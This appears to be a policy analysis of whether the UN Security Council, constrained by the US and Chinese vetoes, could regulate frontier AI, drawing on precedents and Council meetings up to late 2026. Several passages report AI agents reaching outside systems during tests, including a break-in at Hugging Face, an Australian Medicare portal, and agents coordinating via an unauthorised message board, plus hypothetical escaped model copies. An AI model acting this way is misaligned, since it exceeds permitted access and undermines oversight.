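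Estonia and South Korea organised open debates on cyber threats in June 2021 and June 2024. After the 2021 debate, Estonia asked the other members about a presidential statement that would stress responsible behaviour by states and note that existing international law applies online. Members disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared that the Council would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly. Estonia dropped the idea, and no permanent member had needed to use a veto.

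The Council has done no better with particular incidents. In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit government bodies, courts and media in Georgia, which wrote to the Council about it the following February. Some members doubted that the incident was serious enough for an open meeting, so the Council discussed it behind closed doors on 5 March 2020 under "any other business". Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied this and said nobody had produced evidence. The discussion had no formal outcome.

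Other governments have accused the United States. Iran has repeatedly written to the Council about Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged its nuclear facilities, and has blamed Israel, which it says had American support. Russia has alleged that the United States was behind more than 12 million cyberattacks on the website of its election commission. Governments hardly ever use the language of Article 39 in these letters, and they seldom ask for a meeting on the incident. They may see little point in asking for measures that the accused can veto. They also have trouble proving who was responsible, because investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a particular machine without learning who ordered it.

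The permanent members also disagree about the law. The United States, Britain and France hold that a cyber operation with effects similar to a conventional strike can be an armed attack, which would entitle the victim to defend itself. Russia says there is no consensus on this, and China urges caution. China and Russia want new binding rules, while some other governments consider existing law and voluntary norms sufficient.

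The Council has been much more active on terrorists' use of technology. Its resolutions since 2001 deal with online recruitment, financing and incitement, and in resolution 2396 of 2017 it ordered all states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. The permanent members could agree, as they did on resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, because the targets were private groups that none of them wanted to protect.

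### Accusations of force: Nicaragua, Salisbury and Ukraine

On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by training, arming and financing rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government, and must stop. Nicaragua then turned to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter, which allows a state that wins a case to do so if the loser does not comply.

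In 1986 five members put forward a draft calling for full compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. On 31 July eleven members voted for it, France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed it (*Excerpts from Verbatim Records Discussing I.C.J. Judgment in Nicaragua v. United States*, 1986). On 28 October the Council voted on a second draft, and every member voted as it had in July.

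According to the United Nations record of the October meeting, the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, argued that the Court had no jurisdiction and that the draft was one-sided because it ignored Nicaragua's own aggression against its neighbours. He also complained that it left out the peace process led by Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Venezuela. But the United States had also vetoed the July draft, which supported that process. Britain did not challenge the October draft on legal grounds and abstained because it thought Nicaragua had largely brought its troubles on itself. Ghana's ambassador accepted that the veto was legitimate but regretted that it had kept the Council from upholding the Court's judgment. On 3 November the General Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for immediate compliance with the judgment (UN General Assembly, *Judgment of the International Court of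 Justice of 27 June 1986*, 1986).

In the Salisbury case, both Britain, the accuser, and Russia, the accused, had a veto. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Council it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible, and members met on 14 March to discuss Britain's letter, according to the United Nations' *Moscow ‘Highly Likely’ Behind Salisbury Chemical Attack*. Russia called the charge irresponsible. It requested the next meeting, in April, and accused Britain of staging "a theatre of the absurd", as the United Nations' *Full Investigation Must Swiftly Identify, Apprehend Perpetrators, Security Council Hears* reports.

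Later in April the UN's disarmament chief briefed the Council on information from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body that investigates chemical attacks (summarised in Security Council Report's *S/PV.8237*). In September Britain announced that the suspects were Russian military intelligence officers and then returned to the Council, where its ambassador gave an account of the inquiry (United Nations, 2018).

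The Council took no decision at any of these meetings, and nobody put a resolution to a vote. Members could not even agree on a press statement. Russian state media reported that Britain had blocked a Russian draft statement calling for an "urgent and civilized" investigation (*UK blocks Russia's draft UN Security Council statement on Skripal poisoning case*, archived by News Sniffer). The draft would have committed the Council to an inquiry without mentioning the British finding.

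The clearest case is Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, while it held the Council's presidency. The next day the Council voted on a draft resolution by the United States and Albania, with 81 co-sponsors, demanding that Russia stop its attack and withdraw its troops. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. According to IntelliNews' *Russia vetoes UN resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine*, the sponsors had softened the text to say that the Council "deplores" the aggression, so that China would abstain rather than veto. The softer text left Russia more isolated but could not change the result, and the General Assembly took up the matter instead.

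On 30 September 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions. Ten members voted for the draft and four abstained. The sponsors described the annexation in the text as "a threat to international peace and security", according to UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council resolution condemning attempted annexation of Ukraine regions*. The veto therefore also prevented the Council from determining that Russia's own conduct was such a threat.

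On 24 February 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council adopted resolution 2774, which the United States had drafted. The resolution called for a swift end to the conflict but did not blame Russia for the invasion or demand that its troops leave. Russia voted in favour.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Permanent member involved, and how | Text adopted? | What the text required, or would have required |
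|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 1986 | United States: backed rebels and lost a court case over it | No, two American vetoes | Compliance with the judgment |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Russia: accused by Britain of a nerve-agent attack | No, and no resolution came to a vote | Nothing |
| COVID-19, 2020 | China: the outbreak began there. United States: in dispute with China and WHO | Yes, resolution 2532, after 100 days | A ceasefire in conflicts on the agenda, and nothing about the origin of the virus |
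| Cyber operations, since 2016 | Russia and the United States: accused of attacks | No separate text | Nothing |
| Climate change, 2021 | China, Russia and the United States: large emitters | No, Russian veto | Reports, analysis and staff training |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia: invaded and annexed territory | No, two Russian vetoes (a neutral text followed in 2025) | Withdrawal of troops and reversal of the annexation |
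| Weapons in space, 2024 | Russia: accused of developing a banned weapon | No, Russian veto | Compliance with an existing treaty |

The Council did not place a duty on a permanent member concerning the disputed conduct in any of these cases. Permanent members prevented it by vetoing drafts in four cases and by bargaining or withholding consent in the other three. Counting only vetoes would therefore miss three of the seven cases.

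Weakening a text did not reliably make it easier to pass. Russia vetoed a request for a climate report as well as a demand that it withdraw from Ukraine. The COVID-19 negotiators succeeded because they removed the words that the United States and China could not both accept, which concerned the two governments' own conduct. Negotiating an AI resolution the same way would probably produce a text about a danger both governments are comfortable discussing, such as terrorists' use of AI, with no limits on their own developers.

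Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because they were contentious. Disputes that a permanent member settled quietly or kept off the agenda are harder to find, and including these two kinds would shift the conclusion in opposite directions. The cases also differ in what "involved" means. Russia sent an army into Ukraine, while China was involved in the pandemic because the outbreak began on its territory and others criticised its response.

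The evidence on China is especially limited. China cast none of the six vetoes, while Russia cast four and the United States cast two, both in 1986. China abstained on climate change, Ukraine and weapons in space, and voted for both Nicaragua drafts. In the COVID-19 talks it accepted a compromise after the United States had done so. China may have had less reason to block these texts because Russia was willing to veto, and none of them would have restricted a Chinese industry. None of the seven cases involved a proposal that would have bound the United States and China equally, with each accepting limits in return for limits on the other.

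## Consent: what the United States and China have and have not accepted on AI

In the COVID-19 talks, the United States and China bargained for weeks over how to refer to a disease and a UN agency. They have not reached that stage on frontier AI. Their record consists of speeches in the Council, votes in the General Assembly and one short agreement with each other, which carry different weight. A government can agree to discuss AI in the Council without letting inspectors into its laboratories, and it can let inspectors in without accepting binding limits on what its companies may build.

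### What a state can consent to

Discussing a subject in the Council requires the least consent. Nine members can put it on the agenda over any objection, so no single state's agreement is legally necessary. A government concedes nothing by attending and speaking, though its statements show how it sees the subject.

Inspectors need permission from the state that controls the site, unless the Council orders the inspection under Chapter VII, as it did in Iraq in 1991. The United States and China could each veto such an order, so inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre only if its government let them. Once inside, they might count chips, read the logs of a training run or test a model before its release.

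Some testing requires no permission. CAISI, the American testing centre, could assess DeepSeek V4 without going to China because DeepSeek had already released the model. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without permission, however, and new capabilities appear in unreleased models first.

Neither the United States nor China rejects foreign inspectors on principle. Both have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries. But the 1998 act that put the convention into US law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The United States would probably want the same right in an AI agreement, since model weights and training methods are what a rival would most like to steal.

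The United States could accept binding limits on AI through a treaty or a Security Council resolution. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A resolution binds the country under Article 25 of the UN Charter as soon as the Council adopts it, and the United States can allow its adoption by abstaining. In theory, then, a president could accept a limit on frontier training without asking Congress. The resolution would not by itself bind AI companies. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court ruled that private citizens could not enforce a Council resolution on Namibia in American courts. To bind a developer, the government would have to use existing powers or obtain a new law.

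### Five Council meetings

The Council's monthly president convened each of the main formal meetings on AI.

| Date | Presidency | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | AI and international security in general |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | AI and international security in general |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate, in which non-members can also speak | AI and international security, including military uses |
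| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing | Safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Open debate | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change |

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, opened the Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI by calling it historic and said that the biggest changes from AI were still to come (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also spoke. Guterres welcomed proposals for a new UN body to govern AI, which some governments had suggested modelling on the IAEA.

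Members also held informal sessions, known as Arria-formula meetings. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one in December 2023 on disinformation and hate speech, hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates, and one in April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI, hosted by France, Greece and South Korea.

All five permanent members appear to have accepted discussion of AI in the Council. The United States chose AI as a subject for its presidency in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the verbatim record, shows that members adopted the agenda without a vote. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that they did so again in 2025. By contrast, Russia forced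 procedural votes over the Iran sanctions committee twice in 2026.

During the three-hour debate in 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that its misuse, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*.

On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It followed incidents that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. He had invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak, along with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN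 and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

Two of the speakers asked governments to go well beyond discussion. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, Stanciuc reported, which would be a binding limit in any country that adopted it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such verification would require some form of inspection.

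According to Xinhua, the other proposals were about information. Altman wanted quick, accurate incident reports and common standards for measuring capabilities. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted mandatory sharing of complete agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Such a trace might settle the dispute over the Australian Medicare portal.

Amodei's speech weakens the objection that developers could not tolerate verification, but an American executive cannot consent on behalf of the United States.

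In November, Guterres asked the Council's members to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

None of the five meetings appears to have led to a resolution or presidential statement on AI. The closest text the whole Council has adopted is a presidential statement from October 2024 on scientific developments in general. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member of the four, issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed. A joint statement represents only its signatories' views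 and needs no one else's agreement, so members tend to use one when they cannot get, or do not expect, consensus among all fifteen.

### The American position

The United States has changed its position more than any other permanent member. Under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and convened the Council on the subject that December. Under President Trump, it has treated international rules for AI as a threat in themselves. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said national independence and cooperation between statesmen offered a better path.

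A year later, after the summer's incidents, Kratsios returned with much the same message. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting also has him saying that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's.

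Kratsios objected to dialogue turning into governance, not to dialogue itself, which leaves some room for an agreement with Beijing. A president who values agreements between leaders might accept from Beijing what he would refuse from the UN. One reasonable argument for the refusal is that a global regulator would give a say over American companies to governments that compete with them, and to some that censor their own citizens' use of AI. That argument is much stronger against a standing UN authority than against a reciprocal limit, which would bind Chinese developers on the same terms.

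### The Chinese position

China has been more consistent. In 2023 it called for the UN to have the central coordinating role and accused some developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to preserve their technological dominance. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and told the Council that consensus on governing AI was urgently needed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN.

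In the November 2026 debate, Ambassador Fu Cong again called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology. But he also urged members not to overstretch the concept of national security or put up technological barriers, and he opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs. People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) summarises the speech. The remark about barriers applies to American export controls on chips. The remark about internal affairs would work equally well as an objection to a foreign inspector at Huawei's Horinger data centre.

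China can support the UN without supporting a role for the Security Council. It questioned whether the Council should deal with COVID-19, and it argued that climate change belonged in a forum where all countries take part. On AI it has put its effort into wider bodies. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024 and leads a group of friendly governments on the same subject. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the group in May 2026 that global governance must keep up with the technology (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). In those bodies China can expect support from developing countries that want access to AI more than they want limits on it.

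China's public position is therefore compatible with outcomes as different as a UN treaty with real inspection and a UN process in which every country has a voice but no laboratories are inspected. In the reported speeches, Chinese officials do not offer access to the country's AI developers, so it takes fewer assumptions to read China's position as support for the second.

### Russia, the United Kingdom and France

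In 2023 Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all. Its delegate said that the subject needed professional, scientific discussion, which might take years and was already under way elsewhere. By September 2026 Russia was discussing the substance. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, its deputy ambassador said that human control over AI must come first, that each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give every participant a veto, so Russia could reject limits that Washington and Beijing had both accepted, for the sake of its armed forces or simply to extract a concession.

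Britain brought AI to the Council and has remained involved in the subject. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the 2025 debate in his speech *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was on the horizon. In September 2026 the foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and its makers transparent, and that countries would gain the full benefits only with regulation. But at a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in declining to endorse the final statement, which China signed.

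France has made the fullest case that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities. At the September briefing, it argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent, Barrot relied on the summer's incidents instead. He wrote that models acting outside the limits their designers set are a real threat, and that governments would be naive to think they knew of every incident.

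The two grounds concern different people. Like the argument behind resolution 1540, the argument from dangerous expertise is about terrorists, and all five permanent members have voted for texts of that kind. The argument from loss of control is about the developers, which were American companies in every incident Barrot described. He used the word "threat" as Article 39 does, but a minister's article is not a threat determination under that article, and the United States could veto such a determination.

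Barrot also told the Council that capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. He called the September meeting the first step in an international effort that would be slow but irreversible. There is reason to doubt that the effort is irreversible, because American policy reversed within a year of the meeting that Blinken chaired.

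### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions are better evidence of consent than Council speeches, because members sometimes have to vote on them. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI without a vote, an American one in March and a Chinese one in July, so each government allowed the other's to pass.

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and confined both to non-military uses of AI. The Panel's forty experts assess evidence and serve in a personal capacity. The Dialogue is a meeting open to all governments, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, a briefing on the resolution, describes tension between supporters and sceptics of central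 governance and predicts that it will grow once the new bodies need money.

Washington's objection surfaced the following February, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia, France and Britain voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only publish assessments, so the vote shows that Washington objects to a UN body that studies AI, not only to one that might regulate it.

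The panel has gone ahead without American support. In September 2026, as the Assembly opened, it published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The American government could not have stopped this report on an American company, but the panel had no power to demand the company's records. At that Assembly session, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

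China also gave up little by voting for the panel. It has no inspectors and issues no orders, and its first prominent case was an American failure. A report on a Chinese company would be a harder test of Beijing's support.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed with each other

The two governments have been talking about AI outside the UN since May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is the clearest limit on AI that both have accepted. It is not legally binding, has no means of verification, and covers what armed forces do with AI, not what companies build.

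Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), written for a meeting in July, described the two countries as moving apart. Two months later Xi visited Washington. Before the talks, Trump wrote on social media that superintelligence would be a major subject but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

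The summit ended on 25 September, two days after the Council's briefing. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI in place of AI, The New Indian Express reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement covers the same two arrangements but uses the term "artificial intelligence", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

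The difference in names could matter. Superintelligence, taken literally, means future systems that outperform people at nearly everything, so a government could say that a dialogue on it excludes an ordinary break-in by today's agents, which a channel for AI incidents would cover. More likely, the American name reflects Trump's taste, and officials will work on the same list of problems under either name.

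Both governments scheduled the next round for November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the AI round took place.

Accepting the channel commits the two governments to little more than discussion. Each decides what to tell the other, neither gains a right to check what it is told, and either can stop answering. They would still have to settle what counts as an incident, how soon to report one and whether the duty covers private companies' tests. Two days before the summit ended, Bengio had asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident.

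States can agree to notify each other before they accept stricter commitments, and they sometimes do so quickly after an accident. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to report nuclear accidents that could affect its neighbours. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. The September channel between the United States and China is weaker, because it has no other members and, as far as the two governments have made public, imposes no legal obligation. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent reached, is not a member.

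Exchanging information asks more of a government than discussion and less than inspection, so the table adds it to the three kinds of consent.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in the Council | Accepted, and convened a meeting in 2024, but opposes any move towards governance | Accepted, with a preference for bodies in which all states take part |
| Exchange of information | Accepted with China, but voted against the UN panel | Accepted with the United States, and voted for the UN panel |
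| International inspection of AI developers | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Binding limits on frontier development | Rejected | Not accepted, though open in principle to rules made through the UN |

### Four situations

How much this matters depends on where a dangerous system is and what the government there wants.

| Situation | Who must consent | Closest older case | Where the likeness weakens |
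|---|---|---|---|
| The system is in a state without a veto | The five permanent members, by voting yes or abstaining. The host state's consent is unnecessary | Iraq, North Korea and Iran | The company or the chips may be American or Chinese |
| It is in the United States or China, which asks for help | The host government, and the other permanent members if the Council adopts a resolution | Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | The host is powerful, and its main rival is among the possible helpers |
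| It is in the United States or China, which refuses | The refusing government, which can veto any order | Nicaragua in 1986 and Ukraine in 2022 | The government may not have caused or wanted the danger |
| Copies run in many states | Each state for the servers on its territory, and all five permanent members for a duty on everyone | HIV, and resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction | A state can switch off a server but not an epidemic |

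The Council's powers are at their fullest against a state without a veto. It could find a threat to the peace, order the state to shut the AI system down, and cut off the state's supply of chips. South Korea, for example, has AI developers of its own and could not veto a resolution against one of their models. But it is an American ally, and Washington would probably protect it or deal with the matter privately. The permanent members declined to punish India in 1998, when their reasons for restraint were much weaker than an alliance.

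Cases in which no permanent member has a stake may also be rare. If an American company trained a model in a Gulf data centre, or a Chinese company trained one on rented chips in Malaysia, the host country would have no veto but the developer's home government would. Iraq's weapons programme had foreign suppliers, but no permanent member had an interest in keeping it running. A dangerous model abroad, however, could belong to a company that its home government regards as a national asset.

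**A veto holder that asks for help.** In April 1986, while the Chernobyl reactor was burning, Soviet diplomats asked West Germany and Sweden how to put out a graphite fire. Moscow soon let an American doctor treat patients, but it did not ask the Council for help. A government that had lost control of an AI system might also seek help without going through the Council. It might ask foreign cloud companies to find and shut down escaped copies, and other states to fix the weaknesses the system was exploiting.

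The incident channel might be useful at this point, since it gives one government a quick way to warn the other. A Council resolution could also help. In 2014 the Council urged states and airlines to keep links with the Ebola-hit countries open, and it could similarly urge states to take down copies of a model. But asking for help would be harder for an American president than it was for the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, who had no rival in the Council waiting to exploit their admission. An American president would have to tell Beijing that an American laboratory had lost control of its best model, and might delay in the hope that the company could fix the problem alone.

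A veto-holding government may have no hostile intent when it refuses to stop a company's AI work. It may believe the company's assurances, doubt that the danger is real, or fear that stopping would give its rival the lead. The United States and China have already stated principles they could rely on to refuse. Washington has said that fast progress is no reason to pause, and Beijing has said that technology must not become a way to interfere in other states' affairs.

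The Council could meet, but it could not order an inspection or a shutdown, because the refusing government would veto it. Britain's complaint about the Salisbury poisoning, which led to several meetings and no decision, is perhaps a closer precedent than Ukraine, because members disputed the facts, as they would with AI. Most of the evidence about an AI system would be on the company's own servers, so the accused state would control much of it as well as having a veto.

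If copies of an AI model were running in many states, no single government could invite the Council in or keep it out, as was the case with HIV. The Council's practical response to HIV reached only UN missions. Resolution 1540 is a stronger precedent because it obliges every state to control private parties on its territory. A similar resolution could require states to shut down copies of a named AI model and punish people who run them. Each government could also act at home without the Council. The United States would have the most machines to check because it has most of the world's AI chips.

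Washington and Beijing would have the strongest shared interest in this case if the copies threatened both and neither government was defending them. They could still disagree over how the model got out. If someone had stolen the weights, the victim would want the others to help. If a Chinese company had lawfully published them, a duty to shut down the copies would threaten the way many Chinese developers release their models, as well as American firms that use them. Delangue told the Council in September that more open-source AI was part of the remedy, because it spreads control beyond a few companies and countries. A resolution on copies would therefore have to treat theft, escape and publication separately, and the two governments are least likely to both accept rules on publication.

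## Enforcement under the Charter when the violator holds a veto

If the United States and China accepted a Security Council resolution on stolen or escaped AI models, Article 25 of the UN Charter would bind them both. But sanctions for breaking the resolution would need a further decision under Chapter VII, which the violator could veto.

### The expected penalty

A government tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with the penalty it should expect. The following expression is the author's illustration, and the numbers are invented:

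Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance the Council acts × size of the penalty

| Violator | Chance of detection | Chance the Council acts | Size of the penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State without a veto | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| The same state, with better detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 45 |
| Ally that a permanent member shields | 0.6 | 0.05 | 100 | 3 |
| The same ally, with better detection | 0.9 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5 |
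| Veto holder | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Veto holder, with better detection | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A state without a veto has a reason to comply if the sanctions it expects would outweigh its gain from breaking the rule. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself, so it keeps the whole gain, however good detection is and however large the penalty would be. Satellite images, chip counts and agent logs improve detection, but by themselves they cannot make Council sanctions a deterrent to the United States or China.

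Assigning zero value to detecting a veto holder's violations assumes that its government would use the veto to protect itself. The government might instead abstain, for example if a company had deceived it or a new administration wanted to disown an old policy. Other governments can also impose penalties without the Council, as the United States and the European Union have done to Russia since 2022. Better detection makes those penalties more likely, so it has some value even against a veto holder.

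A state without a veto may also decide that a violation is worth the penalty. North Korea endured ten rounds of Council sanctions and kept its nuclear weapons.

### Shielded allies

A permanent member can use its veto to almost rule out Council action against another state. China and Russia did this for North Korea in May 2022, when they vetoed tighter sanctions. According to the United Nations record, the American ambassador accused them of choosing to "shield a proliferator" and said that others would conclude they could act with impunity. By Security Council Report's count, Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. The United States has often used its veto to protect Israel.

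In the illustration, a 0.6 chance of detection would deter the shielded ally only if the chance of Council action were above one in three. Even if detection were certain, the chance of Council action would have to be above one in five. The illustration sets that chance low for the ally, but not at zero, because protecting states change their positions. China voted for sanctions on North Korea for eleven years before it vetoed any.

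For AI, a permanent member's power to protect other states with its veto matters most to countries that host data centres for American or Chinese companies. A Gulf government that broke a rule on training runs could expect Washington's protection if an American company was doing the training. If the same government rented its chips to a company that Washington distrusted, it might have no permanent member to protect it.

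### Procedural votes

Under Article 27(2) of the Charter, nine Council members can put an AI incident on the agenda, invite the harmed state to speak and hear outside experts, even if the United States or China votes no.

The Council once stretched this power to cover fact-finding. In September 1959, Laos complained of attacks backed by North Vietnam, and the Council voted ten to one to appoint a subcommittee to examine statements and make inquiries. The Soviet Union cast the one vote against and claimed a veto, but the Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural. The subcommittee visited Laos with the government's agreement.

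A similar subcommittee on an AI incident could take evidence from the victims and from any engineers willing to talk. It could not compel a company to hand over its logs, and the developer's government could keep it out of the country. The Soviet Union never accepted the 1959 ruling, and Washington or Beijing could reuse the Soviet objections to contest a new one.

### The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain

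Article 27(3), which gives the permanent members their veto, also says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". This applies only to decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the decision must also be substantive, a dispute must exist, and the Council member must be a party to it.

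Members observed the rule fairly often at first. In February 1946 the Council's president ruled that France and Britain had a dispute with Syria and Lebanon. France and Britain objected but abstained. India and Pakistan each abstained on Kashmir while they sat on the Council in the early 1950s. Argentina abstained in June 1960, when the Council voted on Israel's seizure of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. No member has since cited the rule as its reason for abstaining. France and Britain are the only permanent members known to have complied.

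One scholar found 16 breaches of the duty to abstain between 1952 and 1990. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft on the planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member pointed out that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own right to vote in future disputes.

Pressure to revive the abstention rule has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. UN members called for full adherence to it in the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration. Trahan's *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly* (2023) also urged states to use it more. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution defining "party to a dispute", but they had not put it to a vote by September (Gaston, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*,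 2026). In July Liechtenstein told the Council that abstention was a "binding obligation" (Government of Liechtenstein, *Security Council open debate on peaceful settlement of disputes*, 2026).

Liechtenstein is right that the Charter's abstention rule still applies. A Charter rule does not lapse because members ignore it, and many governments still insist on this one. To enforce it, the Council's president could rule that a member must abstain, but few presidents would want that quarrel with Washington or Beijing.

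The rule could still be useful for AI, because the Council's Article 34 power to investigate a dispute falls under Chapter VI. If the accused state had to abstain, nine of the other fourteen members could order an inquiry into an AI incident, unless another permanent member vetoed it. The United States might reply that the dispute was between the harmed state and a private company. To answer that, the harmed state would have to accuse the government itself, for example of failing to control a danger it knew about.

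The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII. An accused government could therefore argue that a draft concerned a threat to the peace, which would restore its right to veto. Security Council Report describes a proposal that drafters name Chapter VI in the text to prevent this. Doing so would rule out sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII. The more serious the danger a draft describes, the stronger the accused state's claim to a vote.

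### Uniting for Peace

When the permanent members disagree, a matter can go to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the Assembly adopted resolution 377 (V), known as "Uniting for Peace". Under it, the Assembly may recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting in a situation that Article 39 covers, such as a threat to the peace. The measures can include armed force, but only if the peace has already been broken or a state has committed aggression. Either nine Council members, by a procedural vote, or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. Recommendations need the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

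The procedure adds speed and publicity but no legal power. The Assembly now meets all year and discusses matters before the Council, so it can adopt the same text without an emergency session. The Assembly cannot order sanctions, and Gaston notes that any body it creates needs a state's consent to work on that state's territory.

In 1956 the procedure worked against two permanent members. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a plan agreed with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution calling on Israel to withdraw. On 31 October the Council voted seven to two to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Britain and France voted against it but could not block it. On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5 to urge a ceasefire and withdrawal. Days later it created the first armed UN peacekeeping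 force, which Egypt admitted. British and French troops had left by 22 December.

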